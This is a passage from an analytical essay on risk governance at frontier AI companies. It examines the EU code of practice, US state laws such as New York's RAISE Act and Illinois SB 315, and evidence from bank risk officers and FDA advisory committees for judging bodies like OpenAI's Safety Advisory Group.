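The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Of the seven companies in the first table, only Meta refused to sign the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter includes a commitment on responsibility for severe risks. A company must define who is responsible for what, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy attitude to risk among its staff. Resources include staff, money, computing power and access to information. A healthy attitude includes letting staff challenge decisions and protecting those who report problems. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework for companies that follow the code, with a heading for each of the three requirements.

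The code divides responsibility into four roles. A company can arrange them to suit its structure, but the code presumes that it has met the requirement if it does the following:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks their work creates.
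- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them. This person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance.** Somebody such as a head of internal audit tells the board or an independent body whether the whole system works, with help from outsiders where appropriate.

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it, and it includes the internal audit that Schuett wanted. The code does not require an advisory group. The SAG could do much of the monitoring, but a group that only advises would still need an executive with the right to check on the people who build the models.

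The monitoring rule is the most demanding, because it prohibits a combination of jobs that AI companies seem to favour. Anthropic's RSO has also been its chief science officer. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety department under a vice-president who is also responsible for research. Either company may have given the monitoring role to someone else to comply with the EU rules. OpenAI has a chief compliance officer, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025. But if a compliance officer checked the paperwork while the chief scientist judged the danger, the arrangement would satisfy the rule's wording better than its purpose.

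American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They must also publish frameworks. The main change from California's law is a shorter deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, 72 hours instead of 15 days. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

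A short reporting deadline makes it harder for a company to spend two weeks deciding how to describe an incident, but it does not make the company notice the incident. California alleges that OpenAI took days to learn of the Hugging Face attack. The monitoring OpenAI has added since July will probably do more for prompt reporting than any deadline.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

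The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. Auditors who review only procedures, as in Anthropic's existing yearly check, would catch a company that skipped a required report. But they would find nothing wrong if OpenAI's leadership ignored the SAG, because the company's rules allow that. Like SB 53, such audits could also encourage companies to promise less.

An audit that tests whether safeguards work would be much more useful, and much harder to do well. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI are gaining some of the experience such an audit would require. But OpenAI invited them, and a legal duty would matter most at a company that had stopped inviting assessors.

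### Evidence from banks

No one can yet compare disaster rates between AI companies with strong risk governance and those without it. Banks offer a better test of such governance because there are many of them, they fail more often, and the 2008 financial crisis hit them all at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied about 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They used public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index included whether the chief risk officer was an executive, whether this person was among the company's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of its independent directors had banking experience.

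They then measured the risk of large losses, mainly by a company's average share return on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index before the crisis had smaller losses on those days in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and better profits. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with a lower risk of large losses in the next.

Cautious banks may be more likely to hire powerful risk officers, in which case the banks' caution prevents the losses, rather than the officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in culture but not changes in a bank's attitude to risk. For example, a new chief executive who wants less risk may promote the risk officer and sell the dangerous loans in the same year.

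The study is fairly good evidence for having a senior, well-paid risk officer and an active board committee with relevant knowledge. These resemble Anthropic's RSO and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The study also somewhat supports the worry about OpenAI's Preparedness team losing its head, since much of the index measures rank and pay. It is barely relevant to the SAG, because Ellul and Yerramilli did not measure committees of employees who advise the chief executive.

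Banks also differ from AI companies in ways that should lower confidence in the comparison. A bank's risk officer has decades of data on bad loans and a government supervisor who can demand changes, while the head of Preparedness has neither for AI-assisted pandemics. The study also measures losses to shareholders, who have good reason to want a bank to avoid them. Most of the harm from a pathogen would fall on people who own no shares in the company that built the model, so an AI company could protect its investors well and still manage the risk to everyone else badly.

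### Evidence from drug regulation

The expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a closer parallel to the SAG. They vote on whether the agency should approve certain drugs, but the agency makes the decision and does not have to follow their advice.

Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, used FDA records of 409 committee meetings between 2010 and 2021 to compare the committees' votes with the agency's later decisions. The FDA approved 97 percent of the new drugs that committees voted for, and still approved about a third of those they voted against.

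So final decisions can match the advice of a body without a veto in most cases, including most of those in which the advisers say no. But this agreement is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the committee and the FDA read the same trial results, and the FDA might have rejected many of those drugs anyway. Measuring the committees' influence would require knowing how the FDA had planned to decide each case before the committee voted.

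The FDA can overrule its advisers, as it did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers voted that the drug's main trial was not good enough evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021. Three advisers resigned in protest, the decision drew heavy public criticism, and the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. The committee did not stop the approval, but the public could see that the agency had overruled it, and the agency had to defend its decision.

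OpenAI's leadership would face much less of this if it overruled the SAG. FDA advisers are mostly outsiders with careers elsewhere, they usually meet in public, and the agency publishes their votes. The SAG's members are appointed by the people they advise, they meet in private, and OpenAI does not publish their recommendations. A member who resigned in protest might also have to leave the company. OpenAI's leaders are also deciding about their own product, whereas the FDA has no share in a drug's profits.

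For these reasons, the FDA's figures probably overstate how often an AI company would accept a recommendation against a release. They may also understate how often the company's advisers would agree with its leadership, since people who depend on the chief executive have reasons to avoid conflict.

The FDA usually chooses when to consult its advisory committees, and OpenAI's leadership can likewise decide without the SAG. Daval and colleagues counted 50 FDA committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. This discretion is a weakness in both arrangements because an organization that finds its advisers inconvenient can consult them less, and a high rate of agreement would not reveal this. A useful record would therefore have to include the releases on which nobody consulted the SAG, as well as those on which it disagreed.

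OpenAI could publish such a record without giving the SAG any new powers. In the system card for each major release, it could state whether the SAG made a recommendation, what it was, and whether leadership followed it. The company could leave out anything that would help an attacker, and could delay publication by a few months if it feared that immediate disclosure would make advisers less frank. After several years, outsiders could calculate the same two percentages for the SAG that Daval and colleagues calculated for the FDA.
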